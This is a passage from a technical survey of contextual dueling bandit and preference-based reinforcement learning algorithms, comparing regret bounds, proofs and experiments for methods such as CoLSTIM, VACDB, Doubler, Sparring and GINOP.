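Bengs and colleagues claim regret of order √(dT) up to logarithms, but their main theorem for CoLSTIM gives d√T log T. They remove the extra √d by also assuming that the sum of 1/√λ over the rounds is at most c√T, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of V and c is a constant.

This condition conflicts with low regret. Since λ never decreases, it must reach roughly T/c² by the end. The duels must then explore every direction, including that of θ*, enough that their squared utility differences add up to at least ‖θ*‖²T/c². Each utility difference is at most 2‖θ*‖, and the average regret of a duel is at least half its utility difference. Total regret is therefore at least ‖θ*‖T/(4c²), which is proportional to T. Unless θ* is zero, no learner with regret of order √T can satisfy the condition for large T.

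A staged version, Sup-CoLSTIM, does not need the condition. Bengs and colleagues prove regret of order √(dT log K) for it, up to a factor of log^1.5 T. It uses Saha's stages and, like Saha's algorithm, puts the opening duels into the records of every stage, so its proof needs the same repair, a separate opening batch for each stage. Their experiments tested CoLSTIM but left out Sup-CoLSTIM, despite its better guarantee, because staged algorithms tend to perform poorly in simulations.

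In those experiments, with 50 options, ten features and 100 runs per setting, CoLSTIM had lower regret than MaxInP and two methods that ignore features. MaxInP was only slightly better than choosing pairs at random. CoLSTIM took about 7 seconds per run to pick the pairs and MaxInP took about 160, because CoLSTIM scores each option twice while MaxInP examines every pair. Both used a fast approximate estimator that the theory doesn't cover.

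CoLSTIM also outperformed the other algorithms when it assumed the wrong error distribution. In one test, the judge's errors were Gaussian with variance 5 and the algorithm assumed variance 1. This mistake is mild because it shrinks all the estimated utilities by the same factor, √5, and so does not change their ranking. In the other test, the errors were Gumbel and the algorithm assumed they were Gaussian. This test is more informative, although the links for these two distributions have similar shapes.

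### Counting only the better option

On some problems, weak regret is easier to minimise than average regret. If each round offers only two options, the learner can play both and have no weak regret. In the example above, CoLSTIM's weak regret is zero because B takes part in every duel, whereas MaxInP accumulates about 60 in duels between A and C.

Bengs and colleagues state that, for feature vectors of length at most 1, every learner has weak regret of at least order √(dT) on some problem. This matches Saha's rate for average regret. As in the earlier construction for average regret, the options include all vectors with entries ±1/√d, and the learner has to find the one whose signs match those of θ*.

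The published proof tracks the signs of the better option in each duel but overlooks that θ* influences which of the two options is better. With a single feature, the theorem is false because a duel between +1 and −1 always includes the best option.

Grouping the features in twos fixes the argument for even d. Each group has four possible sign patterns, and a duel includes at most two of them. If the true pattern is missing, even the better option has a wrong sign in that group. With weights of ±√(d/T)/8, changing the signs in one group alters the distribution of all T answers so little that, averaged over the four patterns, the true one is missing in at least 31% of the rounds. Each miss adds at least 1/(4√T) to the weak regret. Summing over d/2 groups and T rounds gives weak regret of at least d√T/26 if T is at least d²/64.

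This is the same order as the earlier lower bound on average regret for options that fill the unit ball. A second option can cover one uncertain sign but not d at once. The construction needs 2^d options, so the result doesn't rule out much lower weak regret when there are few options.

### When low variance helps

The bounds so far treat every answer as equally noisy. Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, use the actual variance of each answer, σ_t² = p(1 − p), where p is the first option's win probability. Their algorithm, VACDB, has regret of order d√(Σσ_t²) + d if κ counts as a constant. With the slope written out, the bound is of order

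κd√(Σσ_t²) + d(κ²L² + κ),

where L is the largest slope of the link.

VACDB sorts duels into layers of increasing precision, much like Saha's stages. Within a layer, it gives less weight to duels along poorly tested directions, so that no single answer has too much influence. It then estimates the layer's total variance from the gaps between predicted and observed answers, and uses this estimate to set the confidence radius. A regularisation term replaces the random opening phase, so the options may change arbitrarily from round to round.

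Once the uncertainty is tiny, VACDB picks both options together by maximising (x + y)ᵀθ̂ + β‖x − y‖_{V⁻¹}. The average regret is then at most βw, compared with 1.5βw for CoLSTIM and 2βw for MaxInP. This bound follows from comparing the chosen pair with the two pairs in which x* replaces one of the options. A simpler algorithm, MaxPairUCB, uses this symmetric rule in every round.

As a learner converges, it compares options that are nearly equal, so the outcomes have variance close to ¼. A duel of the best option with itself has variance exactly ¼. The sum of the variances over all T rounds therefore grows like T/4, and the theorem as stated gives only the usual d√T.

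The proof gives a better bound than the one stated, because only exploration rounds, in which the two options differ, contribute to the variance term. The sum of variances therefore stops growing once VACDB has eliminated every option but the best. In the running example, the bound improves little before that point, because a duel between A and B has variance 0.248, close to the maximum of 0.25. The improvement comes from stopping exploration, and when that happens depends on the gap between A and B. MaxInP also stops exploring once it has eliminated A.

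The sum is small during exploration only if the judge would almost always give the same answer for each of most explored pairs. Under the logistic link, however, the variance of an answer equals the slope of the link, so it is at least 1/κ. The first term of the bound is then at least d√(κN) after N exploration rounds. If every explored pair differs by 6 units of utility, the variance is only 0.0025, but κ is 405 and the term is about 20d√N. For evenly matched pairs with κ = 9.5, the term is 4.75d√N. Low variance helps more under a link that stays steep for lopsided pairs, such as a straight line over a bounded range.

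Di and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover a judge who always picks the better option, because such a judge violates their assumption of a positive minimum slope. They still use this judge to illustrate their bound, concluding that regret is of order d up to logarithms because the variance is zero.

Their simulations used five features, 32 options, 4,000 rounds and 128 runs, with each algorithm's confidence radius tuned for best performance. VACDB had the lowest average regret, while CoLSTIM and MaxPairUCB were only slightly better than MaxInP. The much larger gap that Bengs and colleagues found between CoLSTIM and MaxInP may therefore be partly due to untuned settings. In another test, VACDB's regret fell as Di and colleagues multiplied θ* by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. This supports the idea that decisive judges make learning easier, but the theorem doesn't explain the fall, because κ grows exponentially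 with the length of θ*.

*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) extends the approach to utilities that a neural network learns. Its regret bound is of order d√(Σσ_t²) + √(dT), so a √T term remains even when the variances are small. The bound also requires the network's width to grow at least like T⁶. For a thousand rounds that is about 10¹⁸ units, so the theorem doesn't apply to any network that someone could train.

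### Two random favourites

FGTS.CDB, an algorithm by Li, Zhao and Gu, draws two weight vectors independently at random and plays the best option under each, so neither option is chosen as a challenger to the other. As the distribution of the draws narrows, both draws select the same option more often, and the algorithm increasingly plays the best option against itself.

Suppose that the drawn utility difference between B and A is Gaussian with mean 0.16 and standard deviation 0.16, and that C is never chosen. Each draw then favours A with probability 0.16. A is paired with B in about 27% of rounds, and the average regret is 0.025 a round. CoLSTIM with a wide confidence radius would pair A with B in every round and incur a regret of 0.08 a round.

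This is a form of Thompson sampling, in which a learner acts on a random draw from its current beliefs. The standard version can have higher regret than necessary in the worst case, because the draws may be too pessimistic about options that look poor. Li, Zhao and Gu therefore adjust the distribution with a "Feel-Good" term. For the first of the two draws, the probability of a weight vector θ is proportional to its prior probability times

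exp(Σ [η log σ(±zᵀθ) + m · max (x − y)ᵀθ]).

The sum runs over past rounds, and η and m are tuning constants. The sign is plus if the first option won and minus if it lost. The maximum is over the options x on offer in that round, and y is the second option played. The term favours weights under which some option would have clearly beaten y. For the second draw, the first option played replaces y. Subtracting the opponent's utility matches how answers depend on differences. Together with the independence of the draws, it also removes a cross term that couldn't otherwise be controlled in the proof.

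The expected regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, for the Bradley–Terry link and any prior whose logarithm doesn't change too quickly. This is the best possible rate when the options fill the unit ball. The algorithm can handle infinite sets of options because each choice only requires maximising a linear function. CoLSTIM perturbs each option separately, which is impossible with infinitely many options. Even if it chose its favourite greedily, choosing its challenger would require maximising a convex function, which is hard in general.

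The drawback of this method is its sampling step. Li, Zhao and Gu suggest Langevin Monte Carlo, which moves through the weight space in small, noisy gradient steps and gives only approximate draws. Each evaluation of the distribution requires a maximisation for every past round, so the computation grows as data accumulate.

### Regression oracles and continuous options

All these algorithms use known features and a linear utility. Oracle-based algorithms instead fit preferences with a separate routine, called a regression oracle. This can be any routine that predicts answers from a given class of functions with a guaranteed bound on its error. The learner needs only the oracle's predictions.

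*Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (2021) requires an online oracle, which must predict each answer before it is revealed and keep its total squared error low, even if an adversary picks the inputs. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Saha and Schapire, 2025) requires only an offline oracle, which fits a function to a batch of past data. Ordinary training software does this, and offline guarantees exist for many more classes of functions than online ones.

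Saha and Schapire's algorithm solves a regularised min-max problem to find a probability distribution over pairs that does well against the strongest opponent, then draws a pair from it. They define the best-response regret in each round as the average margin by which the best single reply to that distribution would beat the learner's two options. This definition doesn't require utilities or transitivity (a later section covers preferences that have neither). When utilities exist, the best reply is always the best option, and the regret is twice Yue and colleagues' win-probability measure. If the utilities are also bounded, it agrees with average regret up to a constant factor.

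Saha and Schapire prove regret of order K√T for K options and √(dT) for continuous sets of options, both up to logarithmic factors. If d is the number of features, the second rate can't hold for every linear problem, because regret is at least of order d√T when the options fill the unit ball. Most likely, either the short form of the bound leaves out the oracle's error, which also grows with the number of features, or the result covers narrower classes. Their slides label the results "for special classes".

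An offline oracle's guarantee also applies to data like the data it was fitted to. For reward-based bandits, *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees with offline oracles required contexts drawn independently from one distribution. VACDB and MaxInP with regularisation don't need that assumption, so a learner whose questions change over time would have weaker guarantees if it moved to a more flexible model of preferences.

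## Running reward-based algorithms on comparisons

The algorithms in the last two sections needed new rules for choosing pairs. A reduction avoids this by turning each comparison into a reward and passing it to an existing reward-based algorithm. The learner then only has to decide how to choose the opponent.

### One fixed reference

The simplest reduction compares every choice with the same option r. Option x then wins with probability

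μ(u(x) − u(r)) = μ((x − r)ᵀθ*).

Since μ is increasing and u(r) is fixed, the option with the highest win rate also has the highest utility. If a win counts as a reward of 1, this is a GLM bandit with vectors x − r. The theorem for UCB-GLM therefore applies unchanged, under the conditions for differences from the section on estimation. The learner can't drift towards pairing the best option with the worst because it doesn't choose the opponent.

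The theorem bounds regret in win rates by order κd√T. The slope of μ is at least 1/κ, so a gap in utility is at most κ times the corresponding gap in win rate. The weak regret of a round, u_max − max(u(x), u(r)), is at most u_max − u(x). Total weak regret is therefore at most κ times the theorem's bound. The extra factor of κ arises because this argument uses only the theorem's statement. Li and colleagues' proof bounds the utility gaps first and converts them to rewards at the end, so stopping before the conversion gives a bound of order κd√T on weak regret.

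Average regret still grows linearly because the reference takes part in every round. The average regret of a round is

(u_max − u(x))/2 + (u_max − u(r))/2,

and only the first half shrinks as the learner improves. In the running example, the second half is 0.08 a round if the reference is A and 0.78 if it is C. Over 100,000 rounds this adds up to 8,000 or 78,000, compared with about 4,900 in total for MaxInP. Only B would cost nothing as a reference, and a learner who knew that would have nothing left to learn.

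The reference also affects how fast the learner can rank the other options. A beats C 80.2% of the time and B beats C 82.6% of the time, so the learner has to detect a small difference between these rates. By a large-sample calculation that ignores features, ranking B above A by comparing each with C takes between six and seven times as many comparisons as comparing them directly. κ is smaller when the reference is in the middle of the utility range. If utilities lie in [−3, 3], κ is 22 for a reference with utility 0 and 405 for a reference at either end.

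### Doubler: a reference that improves

Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, avoid the linear loss by replacing the reference from time to time. Their algorithm Doubler runs in epochs, with 2^i rounds in epoch i:

1. At the start of the epoch, reset the bandit algorithm.
2. In each round, draw the first option at random from the list of options that the bandit algorithm chose in the previous epoch.
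3. Let the bandit algorithm choose the second option, and give it a reward of 1 if that option wins and 0 if it loses.
4. At the end of the epoch, replace the list with the bandit algorithm's latest choices.

Ailon and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the link is linear, μ(v) = (1 + v)/2. If m is the mean utility of the options on the list, option y wins with probability

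(1 + u(y) − m)/2.

A win is therefore a noisy reward whose mean is half the option's utility plus a constant. The constant is fixed within an epoch and cancels when we compare options. For example, suppose three options have utilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and the best fills half the list and the others a quarter each. Then m is 0.625 and the mean rewards are 0.5875, 0.5375 and 0.2875. The gaps are halved and the ranking is unchanged.

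The regret in each epoch is the sum of the contributions from the first and second options. Let B(n) be the bandit algorithm's regret bound for n rounds. Utility gaps are twice the reward gaps, but average regret gives each option a weight of one half, so these factors cancel and the second options add at most B(2^i) in epoch i. The first options are random draws from the previous epoch's choices, so on average they have the same regret per round as those choices. Epoch i has 2^i rounds, twice as many as the previous epoch, so the first options add at most 2B(2^(i−1)).

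If B(n) = c√n, the sum over epochs is a geometric series, and the total is at most about 6c√T. If B(n) = c log n, each of the roughly log₂T epochs contributes at most order log T, so the total is of order log²T. This extra logarithm appears when Doubler runs UCB, the standard bandit algorithm for options without features, which plays the option with the highest upper confidence bound.

For options with features, Ailon and colleagues use Dani, Hayes and Kakade's 2008 linear bandit algorithm. For one version of it, Ailon and colleagues quote regret of order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors, on any convex set of options. That is too low when the options fill the unit ball, because the best possible rate there is d√T, so d√T is the safer figure.

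The linear link matters more for some bandit algorithms than for others. UCB needs only independent rewards with a fixed mean for each option. Under any increasing link, the best option has the highest mean, so Doubler with UCB works, with an extra factor of κ/2. But a linear bandit algorithm also needs the mean reward to be linear in the features. Under the logistic link, the mean is instead an average of S-shaped curves and depends on the whole list.

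A GLM bandit algorithm can avoid this by using the opponent's features. Once Doubler has drawn the opponent x, the algorithm chooses among the vectors y − x. These vectors change from round to round, which the regularised confidence bounds allow, and the best of them always belongs to the best option. The total regret from the second options is then at most order κd√T, and the argument for the first options doesn't involve the link. So Doubler can reach this rate for any known link with a positive minimum slope, as long as the set of options is fixed. If the options change, those chosen in the previous epoch may no longer be available.

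CoLSTIM chooses a challenger with the same GLM bandit step, using the current favourite as the reference. A GLM bandit proof therefore covers the challenger's utility, and only the favourite needs a separate argument.

### MultiSBM and Sparring

Doubler's regret bound with UCB has an extra logarithmic factor because Doubler restarts UCB in every epoch. MultiSBM, also by Ailon and colleagues, avoids restarts by running K copies of a bandit algorithm, one for each of K options. The second option in each round becomes the first option in the next, and the copy assigned to that option chooses the new second option. Each copy's choices are therefore always compared with the same option, so the copy solves a fixed-reference problem.

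Running K copies might be expected to multiply the regret by K. But a poor option x appears first only if some copy chose it in the round before, which happens only on the order of log T times. The copy for x therefore runs for few rounds, and its own regret is only of order log log T. Almost all rounds go to the copy for the best option. For large T the total regret is of order

log T · Σ 1/Δ,

where Δ is the utility gap between an option and the best one, and the sum runs over the suboptimal options. UCB has the same rate with ordinary rewards. The proof requires the probability that a copy plays a poor option very often to fall quickly enough, which UCB achieves with slightly wider confidence intervals.

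Ailon and colleagues also state, without proof, a version for other links. It requires the best option's advantage over y in a direct duel to be at most γ times the difference between their win rates against any common opponent. The printed condition has γ on the wrong side, where no γ above 1 could satisfy it. The logistic link meets the corrected condition with γ = κ/4. This factor doesn't affect the log T term, because the copy for the best option plays nearly all the rounds and its feedback reflects the direct advantages.

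Sparring is simpler than both. Two bandit algorithms each choose one option, and the algorithm whose option wins receives 1 while the other receives 0. Ailon and colleagues tested it with six options, up to 32,000 rounds and 400 runs per setting. It had the lowest regret in all 16 scenarios, which included the logistic link and preferences estimated from a search engine. They could only conjecture, though, that its regret is comparable to the combined regret of the two algorithms. Each algorithm's rewards depend on the other's changing choices, so the usual assumption that each option has a fixed mean reward fails. They couldn't rule out both algorithms getting stuck on poor options.

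Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, prove a bound for Sparring by using algorithms that don't need that assumption. Write p(x, y) for the probability that x beats y, and let k be any fixed option. Suppose the two sides play x and y, and each loses 1 if its option loses the duel. Their expected losses then add up to exactly 1. If the first side had played k against y, its expected loss would have been 1 − p(k, y). If the second side had played k against x, its expected loss would have been 1 − p(k, x). The two regrets relative to k therefore add up to

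1 − (1 − p(k, y)) − (1 − p(k, x)) = (p(k, x) − ½) + (p(k, y) − ½).

Half of this sum is the average regret in win probabilities, the measure that Yue and colleagues introduced. The identity holds without a link function or utilities, and the preferences may change from round to round. It only requires each side's regret bound to hold when an opponent reacts to its past choices.

Saha and Gaillard use a bandit algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin that has this property. The expected regret is at most 4√(KT) + 1 for any sequence of preferences. If the preferences are fixed and one option beats all the others, it is also at most

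Σ (4 log T + 12)/Δ_k

plus smaller terms, where Δ_k is now the best option's win probability against k minus ½.

The regret bound is logarithmic even though neither side's rewards have fixed means. Suppose one side plays option k with probability p in round t. Up to constants, the algorithm's analysis bounds the regret from this option by √(p/t), while the actual loss is pΔ_k. For any p, √(p/t) − pΔ_k is at most 1/(4tΔ_k). Summing over t gives a term of order log T/Δ_k.

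In the running example with T = 100,000, this bound is about 1,700 in win probabilities, or at most 8,200 in utilities. The MaxInP theorem's bound was about 183,000. The guarantee without features is much more useful with only three options, but becomes less so as K grows, because √K exceeds d when there are more than d² options.

The theorem doesn't settle the original conjecture for UCB and similar algorithms. Saha and Gaillard say that stochastic bandit algorithms can't be used in this reduction because the losses are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. The standard regret proof for UCB therefore doesn't apply, but this doesn't show that UCB fails.

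These results are consistent with Saha's conclusion that any GLM bandit algorithm applied directly to duels has regret proportional to T, because that conclusion is about an algorithm that chooses both options and so gains from a weak opponent. In Sparring, a second algorithm chooses the opponent and is also rewarded for winning. In Doubler and MultiSBM, the opponent comes from past choices that were made to win. Since no part of these systems gains from choosing bad options, ordinary bandit algorithms can work for duels when each controls only one side.

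### Turning comparisons into reward labels

Judges can also compare whole trajectories in online reinforcement learning, where each action affects the situation the learner faces next. If only the final policy matters, a bad reference adds nothing to the loss, so the fixed-reference method becomes attractive again. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses this method to supply rewards to an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm.

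Each episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and r*(τ) is the unknown total reward of a trajectory. A judge prefers τ to τ′ with probability μ(r*(τ) − r*(τ′)). The learner knows μ and a class of candidate reward functions that contains r*. Wang and colleagues' preference-to-reward interface works as follows:

1. Run a random policy once and keep its trajectory, τ₀, as the reference.
2. When the reinforcement-learning algorithm asks for the reward of a trajectory τ, return the stored label if there is one.
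3. Otherwise, check the confidence set, which contains every candidate that fits the answers so far. If all its members agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀) to within 2ε₀, return the value that any one of them gives.
4. If they disagree by more, ask judges to compare τ with τ₀ m times. Find the reward difference at which μ best matches the observed win rate, and return that as the label.
5. After each new set of answers, keep only the candidates whose squared errors on the labels from step 4 add up to at most ε₀²/4.

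All the labels measure reward relative to τ₀, so they differ from the true rewards by a constant. This doesn't change which policy is best.

The labels are also slightly inaccurate, so the reinforcement-learning algorithm has to tolerate errors. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm g(ε)-robust if it finds a policy within ε of the best even when every reward is off by up to g(ε). When there are few states and actions, an error of ε/(4H) per step is tolerable because it changes the value of any policy by at most ε/4, and the difference between two policies by at most ε/2. An algorithm that finds a policy within ε/2 of the best under the inaccurate rewards is therefore within ε of the best under the true ones.

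The interface sets ε₀ = g(ε)/2. Up to logarithms, it needs on the order of

d²/(α²g(ε)²)

answers. Here α is the smallest slope of μ on [−H, H], so 1/α is the constant κ for that range. The number d is the eluder dimension of the reward class at accuracy ε₀. It is the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which the earlier rewards never pin down the next one. For rewards that are linear in known features, it is close to the number of features, up to a logarithm. The class includes an added constant because comparisons determine only differences.

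One factor of d in the query count comes from the number of trajectories that need judging. The interface requests comparisons only when two candidates that fit the earlier labels differ on the new trajectory, which can happen at most d times. The other factor comes from m. To keep the true reward function in the confidence set, the squared errors of up to d labels must sum to at most ε₀²/4, which holds if each label's error is at most ε₀/(4√d). Inverting μ to get a label can magnify an error in the win rate by a factor of up to 1/α, so the required m is of order d/(α²ε₀²).

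With d = 10, g(ε) = 0.1, H = 2 and the logistic link, the formula gives a count of about 900,000 answers, even without constants and logarithms. With H = 10 it gives about five trillion, because κ grows exponentially with the largest possible difference in reward. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a local slope could replace α.

They also emphasise that the number of answers doesn't grow with the number of episodes, which is true if g(ε) doesn't depend on the number of episodes. They show how to make any reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs N episodes robust to errors of 1/N, by replacing each reward with a suitable coin flip, but the query bound then grows like N². Even in favourable cases, judges may give more answers than there are episodes. For 100 combinations of state and action, ten steps and comparisons of single steps, the published bounds give about 260 answers per episode,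 again without constants.

The interface still has a practical advantage over asking judges about every trajectory, because training stops for new answers at most d times and most trajectories need no judging. But the m answers to each question must be independent, so asking one person the same question repeatedly won't work. Wang and colleagues similarly doubt that one person could independently rank many copies of the same two items. If many judges answer instead, they must share the same reward function.

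Wang and colleagues' P-OMLE, a more specialised algorithm, can reduce the number of answers needed. It compares each new trajectory with the reference only once, keeps the candidate models with high likelihood, and follows the policy that looks best under the most favourable of them. Its query bound is linear in d, whereas the bound for the interface running the same kind of algorithm is cubic. However, with P-OMLE the number of answers also depends on how hard it is to learn how actions change the state.

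### Why random outcomes require a known link

If every choice has a fixed outcome, a learner can rank the choices without knowing the link, because the better of two choices wins more than half of their duels. If outcomes are random, a ranking is not enough, because the learner has to weigh the size of a possible gain against the size of a possible loss.

Suppose that a beats b 90% of the time, b beats c 70% and a beats c 95.4%. One action leads to b for certain. Another is a lottery that leads to a 30% of the time and to c 70% of the time. Two links that both fit the comparisons disagree about which action is better:

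| Link | Utility of a minus b | Utility of b minus c | Expected utility of lottery minus b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | 2.197 | 0.847 | +0.066 |
| Straight line, then flatter | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.04 |

The second link equals (1 + v)/2 up to v = 0.8, then rises more slowly and reaches 0.954 at v = 1.2. Its slope is positive over the whole range. The lottery is better under the logistic link, because 0.3 × 2.197 is more than 0.7 × 0.847, but b is better under the second link, because 0.3 × 0.8 is less than 0.7 × 0.4. Even with the exact win probabilities, the learner couldn't determine which link is right.

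Wang and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify even when only two links are possible. (In their printed example, the lottery's two probabilities need to be swapped, since both links favour the certain outcome as written.)

Comparing the lottery's outcomes with b doesn't help either. A random outcome of the lottery beats b with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, which the learner can already calculate from the win rates it has. Even when the link is known, a policy's win rate can be misleading. For a Bradley–Terry judge, the lottery has higher expected utility than b but loses more than half its duels with b. The learner has to invert the link for each outcome and then average the utilities, as the preference-to-reward interface does.

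Known features can sometimes replace knowledge of the link. Suppose the utility is linear and the feature difference between a and b is exactly twice that between b and c. The utility gaps then have a ratio of 2, and b is better under any increasing link.

A step-shaped link, under which the judge always picks the better outcome, removes information even if the learner knows the link. If a always beats b and b always beats c, the reward gaps between a and b and between b and c could be 1 and 0.5, or 0.5 and 1. A lottery with equal chances of a and c is better than b in the first case and worse in the second, but the judge's answers are the same in both cases.

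*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how comparisons can mislead. One policy gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while another always gets 0.01. The first has ten times the expected reward but wins only 10% of the comparisons between them.

They also prove that perfect judgements of outcomes can produce cycles among policies. For instance, three policies might each have three equally likely rewards: 0.2, 0.4 or 0.9 for the first, 0.1, 0.6 or 0.8 for the second, and 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 for the third. The first then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times out of nine on average. All three have an expected reward of 0.5, so a learner that ranks policies by win rate finds a cycle among equally good ones. When preferences have no best policy,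 Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner, which a later section explains.

### Comparing whole trajectories online

Xu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning algorithm works backwards from the last step, using a duelling bandit to compare actions at each state. For each comparison, it tries the actions, follows the policy already found for the later steps, and obtains a preference between the resulting trajectories. With a simulator that can start from any state, this takes on the order of H²SA/ε² comparisons for S states and A actions, up to logarithms. A second version works without a simulator, using an artificial reward to steer the learner towards each state.

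The guarantee assumes that a policy with higher expected reward wins more than half its comparisons, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in expected reward. A linear link satisfies this because averaging over outcomes preserves a linear function. The logistic link doesn't always satisfy it when outcomes are random, as in the case with a win rate of 0.48. The lower number of comparisons therefore depends on a stronger assumption than the preference-to-reward interface does.

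Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, return to the Bradley–Terry model and compare new trajectories with those of a fixed reference policy. Their algorithm fits a reward function and a value function together, and favours combinations that promise a large improvement over the reference. It has to measure the improvement rather than the value itself, because otherwise it could make every policy look better by adding a constant to the rewards. The number of comparisons is of order

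C_cov · d · H³/ε²,

up to logarithms and a constant that depends on how noisy the judge is. Here d is the number of parameters in the functions, and total rewards lie between 0 and 1. The coverability C_cov measures how differently policies can behave. It is the smallest number for which some fixed distribution at each step visits every state and action at least 1/C_cov times as often as any policy does. The bound doesn't require the reward class to have a small eluder dimension.

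Chen and colleagues also show that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail. A wrong reward model can keep the learner in a region where it never collects the data needed to correct the model. The preference-to-reward interface also separates the reward from the reinforcement-learning algorithm, but it avoids this failure by collecting new comparisons whenever the plausible reward functions assign different rewards to a trajectory.

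Feedback on whole trajectories can still be far less informative than a reward for each step. Chen and colleagues construct two-step problems with known transitions, where each step's reward follows a GLM with d features. With a reward after each step, about d²/ε² episodes are enough. With only the total reward, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with d. They regard comparisons as weaker feedback than total rewards, so comparisons offer no obvious way around this result.

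The difficulty comes from summing rewards over steps. The theory of differences applies to whole trajectories when each step's reward is linear in its features, because the total is then linear in the summed features. But if each reward is a nonlinear function of a linear score, the total is generally not a function of any single linear score. The eluder dimension of the total reward can then be exponential in d, and so can the number of answers the preference-to-reward interface needs.

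## Removing the slope constant: GINOP and SI-CDB

The regret bounds for MaxInP and CoLSTIM multiply d√T by κ, which can be very large when utilities are widely spread. In the bounds for GINOP and SI-CDB, two algorithms from September 2026, κ appears only in a term added to the √T term. For linear utilities, that added term grows only logarithmically with T.

### Saturation

Multiplying the weights in the running example by five gives θ* = (4, 3) and utilities of 4.0 for A, 4.8 for B and −3.0 for C.

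| First, second | Difference of utilities | First wins | Slope of the link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, A | 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.214 |
| A, C | 7.0 | 0.9991 | 0.0009 |
| B, C | 7.8 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 |

The answers quickly show that C is bad but contain almost no information about how bad. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this saturation in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. Suppose the true gap between two options is 8 and a model puts it at 12. After a thousand comparisons, the model's expected log-likelihood is only about 1 below that of the true model. If the options are equally good and a model puts the gap at 4, its expected log-likelihood is 1.3 below that of the true model after a single comparison.

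Saturation also makes weak opponents nearly useless for ranking good options. Separating A from B by two standard errors would take about 42,000 duels if each option faced only C, but 24 if A and B faced each other directly.

For utilities in [−S, S], κ grows as e^(2S), from 9.5 at S = 1 to 22,000 at S = 5, as calculated earlier. A regret bound of order κd√T applies this worst case to every duel, but a learner that is doing well mostly compares good options with each other, and their utilities are close enough that the link is steep.

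### The slope at the optimum

The improvement came from work on logistic bandits, which are GLM bandits with yes-or-no rewards and the logistic link. In 2020, Faury and co-authors weighted each observation by the slope of the link at that point, as the matrix H does in the section on estimation. Zhang and colleagues give the resulting regret as d√T + κd², up to logarithmic factors. In 2021, Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes reduced the √T term to d√(s*T), where s* is the slope at the best option.

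Both bounds are for regret measured in expected reward. Near the optimum, a small loss in utility reduces expected reward by about s* times that loss, so the 2021 bound corresponds to a utility regret of d√(T/s*). If the best advertisement on a website gets a click 1% of the time, s* is about 0.01 and d√(T/s*) is about 10d√T.

In the ideal duel, the best option faces itself, so the utility difference is zero and the logistic slope is at its maximum of ¼. The √T term is therefore 2d√T, regardless of the best option's utility. However, comparisons also double the range of the link's input, which makes κ worse.

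### How GINOP chooses a pair

GINOP, by Ben Yahmed and colleagues, works with any class of bounded utility functions that contains the true one. In each round it finds the candidate û with the highest likelihood and keeps every candidate whose log-likelihood is within a margin r of it. Let ω(x, y) be the largest disagreement between any two remaining candidates about the utility difference between x and y. GINOP plays the pair that maximises

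û(x) + û(y) + ω(x, y).

The utility estimates favour good options, while ω favours pairs whose difference is uncertain. Since ω(x, x) = 0, an option is compared with itself only when its estimated utility outweighs the uncertainty bonus of every other pair.

In the linear case, ω is approximately proportional to ‖x − y‖ in the norm of H⁻¹. The rule is then the same as in MaxPairUCB, which Di and colleagues tested in 2023, except that H replaces V. MaxPairUCB already chose both options jointly, although Ben Yahmed and colleagues present this as a distinguishing feature of GINOP.

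In the example above, if the estimates equal the true utilities, GINOP scores B against B at 9.6, A against B at 8.8 + ω(A, B), and B against C at 1.8 + ω(B, C). A against B scores higher than B against B while ω(A, B) is above 0.8. B against C scores higher than A against B only if ω(B, C) exceeds ω(A, B) by more than 7. GINOP can therefore stop playing C while C's utility is still very uncertain.

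The proof starts by bounding each round's regret. Suppose the true utility u is among the remaining candidates, so every estimated difference is within ω of the true one. For the played pair x, y and the best option x*,

u(x*) − u(x) ≤ û(x*) − û(x) + ω(x*, x)

u(x*) − u(y) ≤ û(x*) − û(y) + ω(x*, y).

GINOP could have played x* against y, so the score of that pair is at most the score of x against y. Cancelling û(y) from both scores gives

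û(x*) − û(x) ≤ ω(x, y) − ω(x*, y).

The same comparison for x against x* gives

û(x*) − û(y) ≤ ω(x, y) − ω(x*, x).

Adding the four inequalities cancels every term that pairs x* with a played option, leaving

(u(x*) − u(x)) + (u(x*) − u(y)) ≤ 2ω(x, y).

The left side is twice the average regret, so the regret of the round is at most ω(x, y). This bound involves only the pair that GINOP played, and the answer to that duel helps reduce it.

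(For an ellipsoid, ω is twice the confidence width. The proof needs only a bound on the error of each estimated difference, so a bonus half as large would also work and would halve the regret bound for the round.)

### Separating κ from √T

Write ρ for the average regret of a round and v for the utility difference of the played pair. The losses of the two options add up to 2ρ, so |v| is at most 2ρ. The slope of the logistic function changes by at most ¼ per unit, which gives

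¼ ≤ σ′(v) + ρ/2, and therefore ½ ≤ √σ′(v) + √(ρ/2).

Multiplying by 2ω and summing over rounds bounds the total regret R:

R ≤ Σ ω ≤ 2 Σ √σ′(v) ω + √2 Σ √ρ ω.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum with √ρ contributes at most √(2R Σω²), which is at most R/2 + Σω². Moving R/2 to the left side and doubling gives

R ≤ 4 Σ √σ′(v) ω + 2 Σ ω².

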